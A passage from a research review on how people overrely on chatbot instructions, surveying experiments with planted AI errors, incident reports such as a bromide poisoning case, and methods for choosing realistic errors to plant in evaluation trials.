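Most of these studies record only where people ended up. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, also recorded how they got there, by logging every click, scroll and paste. They recruited 77 people from two universities for three tasks, each with a 15-minute limit and a chatbot that gave plausible misinformation:

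- Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot recommended a wrong order.
- They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's suggestions contained 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices, which participants could check online.

Participants ranked the survival items significantly worse with the chatbot than without it in both settings. For the other two tasks, Liu and colleagues scored each person by the share of planted errors left in their final answer. They published the spread of these scores but no average, so the study gives no overall detection rate.

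The scores wouldn't directly measure how often participants spotted altered facts. An altered fact could be missing from a summary because the participant spotted it or because they left out that part of the article. The same problem arises with any long set of instructions, where a person may avoid a wrong step only because they didn't need it.

In the logs from the trip task, the people who kept the most errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. Those who kept few errors pasted less and edited what they pasted. In the summary and trip tasks, people who kept few errors typically started with a period of careful reading, while those who kept many never did.

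Some of those who followed the chatbot closely had doubted it. In the ranking task, nine participants paused, typed and deleted text, and asked the chatbot to defend its answer, with questions such as "Why are salt tablets useful?" and "But there is no air on the moon?" Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to stick to its errors and justify them, and these participants ended up accepting its ranking. In the terms used here, they detected the error but still overrelied on the chatbot. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me".

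Real chatbots sometimes back down when a user challenges them, so the experiment may exaggerate how often people accept wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also told participants to do the tasks with the chatbot, and warned them that they might be paid less if they didn't take the work seriously. That probably encouraged some people to use answers they would otherwise have discarded.

### How sure the AI sounds

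In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt, using medical questions and an invented AI search engine. The 404 participants agreed with the AI less often when it expressed doubt in the first person, and they got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

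In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct, and varied the length and wording of its explanations. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its normal explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator who compares two chatbots should therefore keep the length and tone of their instructions similar, or test length and tone as separate factors.

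Expressing doubt is useful only if the AI does it in the right places. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and people accept 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. They then act on 81 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Suppose also that a sentence of doubt lowers acceptance by 15 percentage points, whether the answer is right or wrong.

| Where the chatbot expresses doubt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
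|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 81 | 8 |
| On all 100 answers | 67.5 | 6.5 |
| On 20 answers, 8 of them wrong | 79.2 | 6.8 |

In an invented example, a model that expresses doubt about every answer stops people from acting on 1.5 wrong answers, but also on 13.5 right ones. If it expresses doubt about only 20 well-chosen answers, it stops people from acting on nearly as many wrong answers and only 1.8 right ones. Cautious wording therefore helps little if the model can't tell when it is guessing. Doubt about every answer would probably also lose its effect as people got used to it.

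A chatbot can also decline to answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. When the AI withheld some advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice it did give, while people who didn't tended to accept less.

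All of the advice in that experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was good. The same reaction could be harmful if a chatbot declines some questions but answers others wrongly, because confident users might assume it knows the answers it does give. Nobody appears to have tested this with planted errors. Beginners are the more relevant group for home repairs, and the main risk of withholding advice from them may be that they guess or ask a less careful chatbot.

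### Is it rational to follow a source that is usually right?

It can be sensible to follow an aid that is usually right, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. On that view, the participants in these experiments behaved sensibly, and the researchers tricked them by supplying an AI much worse than the ones they knew. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI isn't always irrational.

This objection still applies to the design Marcoccia and colleagues used, because the participants didn't know that the AI was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to such an AI couldn't be sensible delegation. But when the gain and the loss are both 10 cents, answering makes money on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with the AI put their confidence at about 74 out of 100, so answering was the right choice by their own estimate, although that estimate was too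 high.

A better test is to ask how accurate an AI must be before access to it helps people overall. If access raises accuracy by some gain when the AI is right, and lowers it by some loss when the AI is wrong, the two balance when:

share of AI answers that are right = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the gain from right answers was 25.2 points and the loss from wrong ones was 14.3, so access helped as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. For laypeople judging skin conditions, the gain was 13% and the loss 21%, which gives a threshold of about 62% if both are percentage points measured from the same baseline. A good chatbot would easily beat 36% on short puzzles, so the objection holds for those.

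It is much weaker when errors do serious harm. The formula gives equal weight to the harm from a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one, but a correct wheel torque might save a driver five minutes with the manual, while a wrong one might ruin the studs. If each mistake does 20 times as much harm as each success does good, the threshold in Shaw and Nave's experiment rises from 36% to 92%. People who have learned to trust a chatbot on questions where mistakes matter little may not adjust when they ask one where a mistake could do serious harm.

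The objection also fails where checking is easy, as it did for the flight simulation. In the sneezing task, the original article was on the screen next to the chatbot, so participants could find the altered facts by reading 700 words.

People often fail to get the full benefit of AI when it is right, so they don't simply trust it too much. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it would have done better to follow it more.

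People mainly struggle to tell good advice from bad. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants without rewards or feedback followed right answers only about 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With rewards and feedback, the gap was about 35 points. Evaluators need to measure how often people accept right answers too, because a warning that makes people reject everything will look like a success if the trial measures only how often they accept wrong ones.

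### What the researchers recorded

The experiments also differ in how often the AI was wrong and in what counted as following it:

| Experiment | AI advice that was wrong | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | About half | Answer to a puzzle |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly all | Answer to a question, or declining |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 drafts | Reply to a simulated patient message |
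| Trial in Pakistan | 3 of 6 cases | Written diagnosis |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | Rating of a mammogram |
| Liu and colleagues | Some of the advice in every task | Ranking, summary or travel plan |

These error rates are all probably higher than what people encounter when they ask a good chatbot for everyday instructions. People at home might therefore miss a larger share of the errors than these participants did, just as people missed a larger share of the tools in the luggage pictures when the tools were rare.

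None of the experiments in the table recorded a physical act. Replying to a patient comes closest, because sending the reply is the whole task, but the patients weren't real. Someone who types a wrong torque into an answer box risks nothing. To damage a car, they must also find a torque wrench, set it and tighten the bolt, which gives them more chances to stop. But once the car is on a jack and the old parts are on the ground, they may be less willing to stop than a participant at a keyboard. These figures are therefore better evidence of whether people believe a wrong instruction than of whether they carry it out, which fewer researchers have studied.

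## What happens when people carry out the steps

People who carry out a step have more chances to catch a mistake than people who only accept an answer, but they also have more ways to fail that are unrelated to the instructions. Most of the studies in which people followed AI guidance by hand or in software are small, and none planted a subtle error in otherwise correct steps. They are most useful for showing what people do when the instructions don't match what is in front of them.

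### Looking for a menu option that doesn't exist

In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana gave 16 people tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, such as building an animated project timeline. Participants used two assistants based on GPT-4, one that worked like ordinary ChatGPT and one that also drew on the software's documentation. The researchers rated the plain assistant's help as 38% accurate for PowerPoint and 45% for Excel, compared with 64% and 66% for the assistant with documentation.

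Nobody finished a task. With the plain assistant, people completed an average of 35% of the PowerPoint work and 40% of the Excel work. With the better assistant, they completed 45% and 55%. These differences could have been due to chance, but a study of 16 people could also easily miss a real improvement of that size.

One participant asked how to make a shape move in a zigzag, and the plain assistant recommended a "Zigzag" menu option that PowerPoint doesn't have. The participant searched for it and wondered why "all the burden" of finding it was on them. Ten of the 16 participants couldn't match wrong instructions to the software, and participants were quick to blame their own inexperience. Only three recognised that the assistant sometimes gets facts wrong.

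A missing menu option is one of the clearest signs that an instruction is wrong, but a beginner can also explain it by looking in the wrong place or having a different version of the software. The accuracy figures are out of date, since GPT-4 is several generations old. Beginners may well still blame themselves, though, because the more often an assistant is right, the more reasonable it is for them to assume that the mistake is their own.

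### Assembling products by touch

Blind people depend on instructions more than most, because they can't check a diagram when they're unsure. In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) watched seven blind people assemble a desk organiser and a ring light, and set up and troubleshoot a lamp timer and an alarm clock. Participants photographed or uploaded the instructions and asked tools such as ChatGPT and Be My AI, an app that describes pictures, to turn the manuals into steps they could follow by touch.

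Only one participant completed any task without help in the time allowed, a former carpenter who assembled the ring light. On average, participants got 48% of the ring-light steps right, 11% of the steps for the desk organiser and for setting the timer, and none of the steps in the other tasks. The scoring was strict, since one mistake made every later step count as wrong. The products weren't especially difficult, though. Six sighted members of the research team averaged three to nine minutes per task with the manuals alone.

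The researchers judged that 64% of the AI responses contained confident false statements. When the AI answered about the wrong step, such as explaining how to fix panel F when asked about panels A and D, participants usually recovered by asking again. They did much worse, and often needed the experimenter's help, when the AI invented a part, misdescribed how one worked or got the order of steps wrong.

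This difference makes sense because a person who asked about panel A knows that an answer about panel F is wrong, but a blind person told to find an AM/PM slider that doesn't exist can't easily tell whether the slider is missing or their fingers haven't reached it yet. A sighted person would spot many of these errors immediately, so the percentages don't apply to people in general. The carpenter's success suggests that practical experience can make up for bad instructions, but his experience didn't help him with the timer or the clock.

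Eight blind or partially sighted people did much better in Liu, Kim and colleagues' *AssemblyLens* (2026), which used Gemini 3 Pro to convert the drawings in furniture manuals into text. Human reviewers corrected the text before anyone used it. All eight people assembled both a shoe rack and an office chair, although they needed substantial help in three of the 16 sessions. The two studies used different products and had different rules about helping participants, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much the human review contributed.

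While assembling the furniture, four people fitted a fabric shelf upside down at some point and five left bolts or tubes loose. They corrected some of these errors, but others remained when they finished. The eight participants still rated their own performance between 4 and 7 out of 7, and six rated it above 6. An evaluator who asks people whether a repair went well will therefore miss some failures.

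The researchers also tested their conversion tool on 34 manuals. Three of the texts needed correcting even after reviewers had fixed the errors from earlier stages. Two contained unnecessary cautions, such as a ban on power drills that wasn't in the manual. The third left out that the locking nuts need tightening from both above and below. This omission is a good example of a naturally occurring subtle error, because someone without the drawings would have no reason to suspect anything was missing, and the furniture would probably still stand.

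### Tasks that hardly anyone finishes

The largest trial of AI help with practical work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Participants worked in a laboratory without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was whether they completed a core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

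This result is weak evidence about the effect of wrong instructions, because the researchers planted no errors and people could fail for many other reasons. It does illustrate a problem in designing trials. If only about 6% of people succeed with correct steps, an error that ruined every attempt would lower the success rate by only about six percentage points, or about five people in a group of 77. Khurana and colleagues would have had the same difficulty, since nobody in their study finished anything. To measure the effect of an error on completion, an evaluator needs a task that most participants can finish when the instructions are right.

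### Guidance that watches the work

Some newer systems follow the person's progress through a camera. *RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with an augmented-reality headset, which displays guidance over the wearer's view of the room. The system turns instructions into a map of which steps depend on which, then checks recent camera images against the map every five seconds. If the wearer skips a step or gets one wrong, it highlights the problem and suggests how to recover.

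Twelve people each made microwave scrambled eggs and scented candles while wearing a headset that warned them about mistakes. They did one task with the full system and the other with a version that had the same AI model but no map. The full system caught 16 of 21 skipped steps and raised 5 false alarms. The simpler version caught 12 of 18 but raised 45 false alarms, so only about one in five of its warnings about skipped steps was right. Participants rated the full system 6.1 out of 7 for making errors easier to recognise, compared with 4.0 for the simpler version, but half of them noticed delays, and some warnings came too late to act on.

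One participant using the simpler version repeatedly got instructions to add milk that was already in the bowl, and the eggs ended up too watery. This is only one case, but the participant had poured the milk and so had good evidence that the advice was wrong. The recipe did call for milk, so only the timing was wrong, as with the premature advice in the wound-care study.

Systems like this are designed to catch the user's slips, not errors in the instructions. The map comes from the instructions, so if they gave a wrong torque value, the system would presumably treat it as correct and might even warn a driver who used the right one.

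### How many people act on AI advice at home

Laboratory participants follow instructions partly because a researcher asked them to. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked at what people do after the session. In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

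People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice that mattered little, and more than 60% reported following even the highest-stakes advice. People may not become more careful when more is at risk, but those with serious problems may also have had more reason to act. The researchers didn't vary the stakes experimentally, and they used an AI model to rate them.

The 75.6% is self-reported, and someone could say they had followed the advice after trying one suggestion out of several, so it isn't an adherence rate for procedures. The high figure for the hobby group suggests that people readily say yes to this question. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, so they didn't measure how often people follow dangerous advice. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people treat chatbots as entertainment and ignore their recommendations.

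The polling company Opinium asked about harm directly in a July 2026 survey. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports that 23% of 837 people who had asked a chatbot for personal advice said that wrong advice had caused them "a real problem". Embarrassment or upset was the most common problem (30% of those affected), followed by financial loss (25%) and health scares (24%). The five million in the headline is extrapolated from about 190 people.

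The Uswitch survey asked people whether bad AI advice had ever hurt them, so a person with one bad experience in 500 questions counts the same as a person whose only question went badly. This is a larger problem than the fact that Uswitch, a price-comparison company, was seeking publicity. Respondents could also report only the problems they had noticed and blamed on the chatbot. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people believe bad AI advice has hurt them, but it can't be used to estimate the risk from a single answer.

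### When the world corrects the mistake

Whether a wrong step leads to lasting harm depends partly on how soon its effects show and whether the person can still undo it by then.

Physical parts often reveal a mistake immediately. One person in the AssemblyLens study skipped the overview, assumed that the shoe rack was a single long shelf and joined all the long tubes together. When the tubes ran out, the person realised the mistake and started again. The misunderstanding was the person's own, but a wrong instruction to join all the long tubes would have led to the same shortage. The same person also forgot to fit a fabric sheet, but the parts didn't reveal this mistake because the frame goes together without the sheet.

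Delayed feedback is more dangerous because the person may repeat the mistake before anything goes wrong, and may have forgotten the instructions by then. The overtightened wheel stud that breaks months later is one example. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical case report, describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online. He used it for three months before he arrived at a hospital, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

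The man had noticed acne, tiredness, poor sleep and unusual thirst before then. These were signs of bromide poisoning, but each has many causes that are more common, and he doesn't seem to have connected them with the salt. When he was admitted, he didn't mention taking any supplements. The doctors suspected bromide because of an odd pattern in his blood tests and advice from poison specialists. The harm was delayed, but he recovered after three weeks in hospital.

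Some mistakes have no visible effect in normal use. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, mentions an entrepreneur who had an AI write a tool for sorting his tax returns and accidentally exposed his tax credentials to the internet. A tool can sort documents correctly while leaking them, so using it would not have revealed the fault. Documented cases of this kind are bound to be atypical, because someone eventually found the problem.

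Feedback is also of little use when a step can't be undone. Alexey Lavrov, a data-recovery specialist in Munich, told Kayser-Bril he had seen several cases in which chatbots encouraged people to rescue a damaged hard drive by running tests and restarting it repeatedly. Those steps can make the damage worse. The person can see that the drive still doesn't work, but the obvious response is to try the next suggestion. Switching the drive off would usually be the safest step, but it looks like giving up.

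An evaluator can break recovery into three parts, each estimated among the people who got through the one before:

chance of recovery = chance that a sign appears in time × chance that the person traces it to the wrong step × chance that they can put it right

If a sign of the error appears in time for 60% of people, half of them trace it to the right step, and 70% of those can fix it, then 21% recover. These numbers are invented, but multiplying them shows why visible feedback isn't enough. In the PowerPoint study, the sign appeared at once and people could act on it without losing anything, yet most still failed to trace it to the right step. With an overtightened stud, the chance that a sign appears in time is close to zero, so the driver's skill hardly matters.

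### What incident reports can show

Reports of real harm are vivid evidence, but it is hard to calculate a rate from them. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, and counted 147 (11%) that involved overreliance. Three language models classified each incident from its title and description, and it counted only if all three labeled it as overreliance. The total covers every kind of AI system and doesn't separate instructions from other output.

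One of the researchers checked 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed with the models on 78. By the published figures, about 70% of the incidents that the models labelled as overreliance were correctly labelled, and about 17% of the unlabelled incidents also involved overreliance. If those rates held for the whole database, about 100 of the 147 labelled incidents and about 210 of the 1,192 others would involve overreliance, for a total of around 310. This is a rough estimate. The researchers describe their sample as half labelled incidents, but their results imply that only 37 of the 100 were labelled.

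Even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't be enough to calculate the risk, because nobody knows how often people follow AI advice without harm. Reports could rise from one year to the next because AI had become more dangerous, more people were using it, or journalists had become more interested. A count of reports also doesn't show whether chatbots cause more harm than the web pages and guesswork they replace.

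The cause of a particular incident is also hard to establish. The doctors in the bromide case never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. The man may have received a similar answer, which would be correct for some cleaning products, and applied it to food himself. He had studied nutrition and thought of the diet as a personal experiment, so he might have tried something equally risky without a chatbot. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which its services aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment.

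Repair shops may not learn that a chatbot's advice led to a mishap unless they ask. Lavrov sometimes asks customers for their chatbot conversations before he starts work on a drive. Two other repair shops told Kayser-Bril that they had not seen a mishap of this kind. Their customers may not have followed bad advice, or the subject may never have come up. Three shops are far too few to tell, and Kayser-Bril found no study of how language models affect the way ordinary users look after their computers.

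Subtle errors are probably the least likely to appear in these records. Doctors identified the bromide because it is a rare poison with a distinctive effect on a blood test. A wheel stud that broke because of a wrong torque figure looks like any other broken stud, and the mechanic who replaces it has no reason to ask where the driver found the figure two years earlier. The only record of the error may be a chatbot conversation that the driver has deleted.

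Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the known harms from inaccurate chatbot output are often isolated cases, but argue that this partly reflects a lack of good ways to measure overreliance. They are right that few reports don't prove there is little harm, but gaps in the records aren't evidence that the harm is large either. A well-documented incident can still show that a particular chain of events is possible and where a check might have broken it. The bromide case, for example, suggests testing whether chatbots tell people who ask for a salt substitute which ones are safe to eat.

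## Choosing the errors to plant

An evaluator studying how people respond to subtle errors usually has to plant them, and the choice of errors largely determines the result. Readers will look careful if all the errors are as easy to spot as the parcel tape, but helpless if only a specialist could find them.

### What software testers learned

Since the 1970s, software testers have planted bugs in programs to estimate how many real bugs they have missed, a technique called error seeding. Suppose a tester plants 20 bugs, and reviewers find 16 of them (80%) along with 40 real ones. If the reviewers catch real bugs at the same rate, the program had 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 real bugs, and 10 are still there. But if real bugs are harder to spot and the reviewers catch only half of them, the program had 80, and 40 are still there. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted bugs match real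 ones, and the same is true of a trial that plants errors in AI instructions.

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) checked that match. They used one program with 38 real faults and seven smaller programs with faults that experienced engineers had written by hand and tried to make realistic. They also made thousands of "mutants", copies of the programs with one small automatic change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. In the program with real faults, sets of 100 tests caught on average 77% of the faults and 75% of the mutants. In the other seven, the tests caught a smaller share of the handwritten faults than of the mutants, with an average gap of 22 percentage points.

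The handwritten faults were probably harder to detect because of how they were selected. The people who first assembled them discarded about 38% of the candidates as too easy to detect and 18% as too hard. The difficulty of the rest therefore reflects these cut-offs more than the mistakes programmers make. Andrews and colleagues had only one program with real faults, so their finding that mutants resemble real faults needs more support than their warning about selection does.

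Recent work with AI-written code often finds the opposite, that planted bugs are too easy. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 AI models reviewed chip designs. On the same 42 designs, they missed real bugs made by AI in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) but automatic mutations in only 9 of 504 (1.8%). *BugPilot* (2025) reports that bugs an AI inserts on request are less varied and typically far simpler than real ones. These results concern code, and Mahmud's reviewers were models, so the sizes of the gaps don't apply to people reading repair instructions.

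People can also plant errors that are harder to spot than natural ones. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and confirm that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors found these bugs harder to spot than natural ones. That isn't surprising, because a person had already caught the natural bugs in the comparison.

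Planted errors can be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, depending on who wrote them and which ones the researchers discarded.

### Natural or planted errors?

Natural errors, the ones a model makes by itself, are realistic by definition, but an evaluator may have to read a lot to collect enough of them. If one procedure in 50 contains a subtle error with serious consequences, an expert has to check about 1,500 procedures to find 30 such errors. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs with both human and AI bugs, uses planted AI bugs on the grounds that gathering natural ones at scale is infeasible.

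Many natural errors are also unusable once found. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) needed pairs of programs that differed only by a bug fix. They started with 1,179 changes that programmers had labelled as bug fixes and ended up with 357 usable pairs. A chatbot's procedure can have the same problem, since one that gives the wrong torque may also be vague about the jack. If readers then do badly, the evaluator can't tell which fault was responsible.

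Comparing natural and planted errors is tricky for a similar reason. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students on a programming course who used an AI to write code. The system usually added a small bug, such as counting each item twice, if the AI's code was correct, and left the code unchanged if it was already wrong. Students resolved 89.9% of the planted bugs at their next attempt, but 51.2% of the natural ones. When they edited the code themselves, the median change was 4 characters for planted bugs and 24 for natural ones.

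Students saw planted bugs only after writing a request good enough for the AI to solve the task, whereas natural bugs often came from badly worded requests. Although the planted bugs look much easier to fix, Pădurean and colleagues therefore don't treat the gap as a fair comparison of difficulty. The students also knew that the code had failed its tests, so the study measured whether they could repair bugs, not whether they would notice them.

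Planting errors lets the evaluator give two groups instructions that differ in only one step, so any difference in what the groups do is due to that step or to chance. But some natural errors have no planted equivalent. In Just and colleagues' study of software faults, tests able to catch simple artificial faults would also catch 73% of the real ones, but 17% of the real faults had no such link to any artificial fault, even allowing for better ways of making artificial faults.

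Real mistakes often affect several places at once. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites research in which at least half of real faults involved several places in the program. Similarly, a chatbot that has mistaken one gearbox for another might give the wrong oil, the wrong quantity and the wrong drain plug, all consistent with each other. If an evaluator changes only the oil, the instructions become inconsistent, and a careful reader may notice.

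The choice depends on the purpose of the trial:

- To estimate how much harm a particular chatbot does, use natural errors from that chatbot, or at least copy their mix.
- To compare kinds of error, or to test whether a warning helps, use planted errors, because small differences between texts would otherwise hide the effect.
- To do both, plant most of the errors and include a few natural ones. If readers notice the natural ones much more or less often than planted ones of the same type, the planted ones are a poor substitute.

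The planted errors should be based on a study of real ones. *WebTestPilot* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing websites, took a random 10% of 2,043 real bug reports, sorted them into categories and then created bugs to fit those categories. An evaluator could do the same with errors that experts find in a chatbot's procedures. The experts should check every value against the manual, or they will mostly collect errors that are easy to see.

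BugPilot collected bugs that an AI made by accident while adding features to a program. These were harder for other models to fix than bugs the AI made on purpose. An evaluator could adapt this method to procedures by asking a chatbot for instructions on obscure products with web search turned off, having an expert find the mistakes, and correcting all but one. The result would be a natural error in an otherwise sound text. This probably won't give a realistic mix of errors, since models make different mistakes on obscure products than on common ones.

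### Six types of error

The categories below draw on the classification that Rogers and colleagues used for corrections to aircraft manuals, adapted for use at home.

| Type | Everyday example | What could reveal it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or unit | A cake recipe calls for a tablespoon of baking soda instead of a teaspoon | Another recipe, or experience |
| Right for another model | Holding the reset button for ten seconds restarts one router but erases the settings on another | The manual for that exact router |
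| Wrong order | The steps for changing phones erase the old one before moving the sign-in codes | Thinking the steps through |
| Missing prerequisite | The steps for painting a glossy door leave out sanding it | Knowing why paint sticks |
| Missing check | The steps for fitting a barbecue's gas hose leave out testing it for leaks | Knowing that gas joints need a test |
| Missing warning | The steps for cleaning a bathroom use bleach but don't warn against mixing it with other cleaners | The label on the bottle |

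The last three types contain no wrong sentence for the reader to doubt, so asking participants to underline the mistake will produce nothing useful. The question has to let them say that something is missing.

It is better to take the mix of error types from the chatbot under study than from the aircraft records, and the types don't need to appear in equal numbers. The mix can evidently vary a lot between sources. Errors about which aircraft a procedure applied to made up 12% of the requests at one manufacturer and none at the other three. Across the records, missing, wrong or unnecessary steps made up about 31% of requests and warnings only 2.5%, probably in part because a missing warning doesn't stop anyone from working.

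An expert should confirm that every planted error really is one. Mahmud found that 6 of the original 120 "buggy" designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six made up half of the bugs that the AI reviewers had supposedly missed. Planting a wheel torque slightly above the recommended figure but within the carmaker's tolerance would distort a trial in the same way, because readers who accepted it would be counted as fooled when they were right.

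The new wording also has to fit the rest of the text. If a later step repeats the torque, it needs the same wrong value, unless the contradiction is intentional. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a set of planted bugs in machine-learning code, rates its bugs for realism from 1 to 5. The lowest-rated bugs are overt sabotage, with invented comments to justify them. A similar rating would help screen out clumsy errors in instructions, though a realistic error can still be easy to notice.

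### Measuring salience before the trial

Experts' guesses about how noticeable an error will be aren't good enough for choosing which errors to plant. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), the first experiment used textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, and an AI reviewer caught every one in every run. This showed only that the reviewer could catch well-known bugs. When later experiments used bugs that depended on specialist knowledge, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. An evaluator who stopped after the first experiment would have thought the reviewer nearly infallible.

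A better method is to run a pilot with two groups of readers who resemble the trial's participants but won't take part in the trial. Both groups get the same text and the same resources, such as a phone or the product's manual.

1. The first group learns that the text contains an error, and tries to find it. Their success rate shows whether people like them *can* find it.
2. The second group reads the text as if about to do the job, with no hint that anything is wrong. Their rate shows whether people *do* find it.

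People can miss many errors that they are able to detect. In *Realizing that you don't understand*, Markman (1979) gave children texts that contradicted themselves. The children remembered the information and could reason well enough to see the contradictions, but those aged about 8 to 12 didn't compare the conflicting statements unprompted.

Suppose 40 people in each group read each of three texts, with these invented results:

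| Error | Found when told to look | Noticed in normal reading | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | Obvious |
| B | 90% | 20% | Subtle because readers don't check |
| C | 15% | 5% | Subtle because most readers can't tell |

The first column roughly measures the share of readers who have the information they need. Dividing the second column by the first gives the share of those readers who use it, about 22% for error B (20 ÷ 90) and 33% for error C (5 ÷ 15). A reminder to be careful might help a lot with B but can't do much for C, because even people who were looking for that error usually missed it.

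Forty readers are enough to separate obvious errors from subtle ones but not to rank the subtle ones, because a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 35%.

Readers in the first group should have to explain the error as well as point to a step, because some will pick the right step by luck. In Mahmud's study, one weak model showed a similar gap, labelling 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but correctly explaining the fault in only 41%.

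The second group is harder to measure, since asking people whether they noticed a mistake tells them there was one. The evaluator can first ask an open question, such as what they would want to look up before starting, and mention errors only afterwards. Some readers of a correct version should get the same questions. If 10% of them doubt the correct torque and 20% of the other readers doubt the wrong one, general caution could account for about half of the doubts about the wrong torque. Eye tracking avoids the need for questions. Kim et al. (2018), who studied beginning readers, recommend it because people reread passages that don't make sense to them, even when nobody has told them to look for problems. But people also reread sentences that are merely difficult, and few evaluators will have the equipment.

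Liu and colleagues used pilots of their chatbot experiment to set the time limits and task difficulty, but they chose the planted errors by hand. This makes it hard to tell whether someone who kept many errors read carelessly or was given errors that almost nobody could spot.

#### Why the trial can't measure its own errors

Calling an error subtle because most people in the trial missed it is circular, since no result could then contradict the claim that people miss subtle errors. It would also exaggerate the difference in miss rates between subtle and obvious errors. Suppose a trial has ten errors, each with a 50% chance of being missed, and 20 people read each one. By luck, people will miss some errors more often than others. If the evaluator labels the five most-missed errors "subtle" and the rest "obvious", the miss rates will average about 58% and 42%, even though all ten errors are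 equally hard to spot. With fewer readers, the false difference would be larger.

Mahmud handled this problem well. The benchmark's "Hard" set contains the designs that at least half of the models got wrong, but Mahmud recommends using it to test future models, not to judge the models whose results were used to select it.

Researchers can choose errors by how often people detect them, as long as those people aren't also the trial's participants. In software testing, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) replaced a standard set of planted faults that its authors considered too easy, since tests caught 60% of them on average. Using harder faults makes sense for comparing test methods, because all the methods look good on easy ones. But the detection rate on hard faults doesn't show how many ordinary faults the methods would catch,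 and a trial that plants only hard-to-see errors likewise doesn't show how many ordinary errors people would catch.

### One step in three versions

The best way to isolate the effect of subtlety is to write the same step in several versions and give each reader only one. For the wheel nuts, a matched set could look like this:

| Version | Wording | Torque if the reader follows it |
|---|---|---|
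| Correct | This car's wheel nuts need 100 newton-metres. Set the wrench to 100 newton-metres and tighten each nut. | 100 newton-metres |
| Subtle | This car's wheel nuts need 100 foot-pounds. Set the wrench to 100 foot-pounds and tighten each nut. | 136 newton-metres |
| Obvious | This car's wheel nuts need 100 newton-metres. Set the wrench to 136 newton-metres and tighten each nut. | 136 newton-metres |

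The two wrong versions have the same length and tone, and they do the same thing to the car, so they are equally dangerous to anyone who follows them. But a reader needs outside knowledge to doubt the subtle version, and can see from the text alone that the obvious one contradicts itself. In *Validation*, van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek treated checking a text against itself and checking it against background knowledge as separate processes, and found that they affected reading differently.

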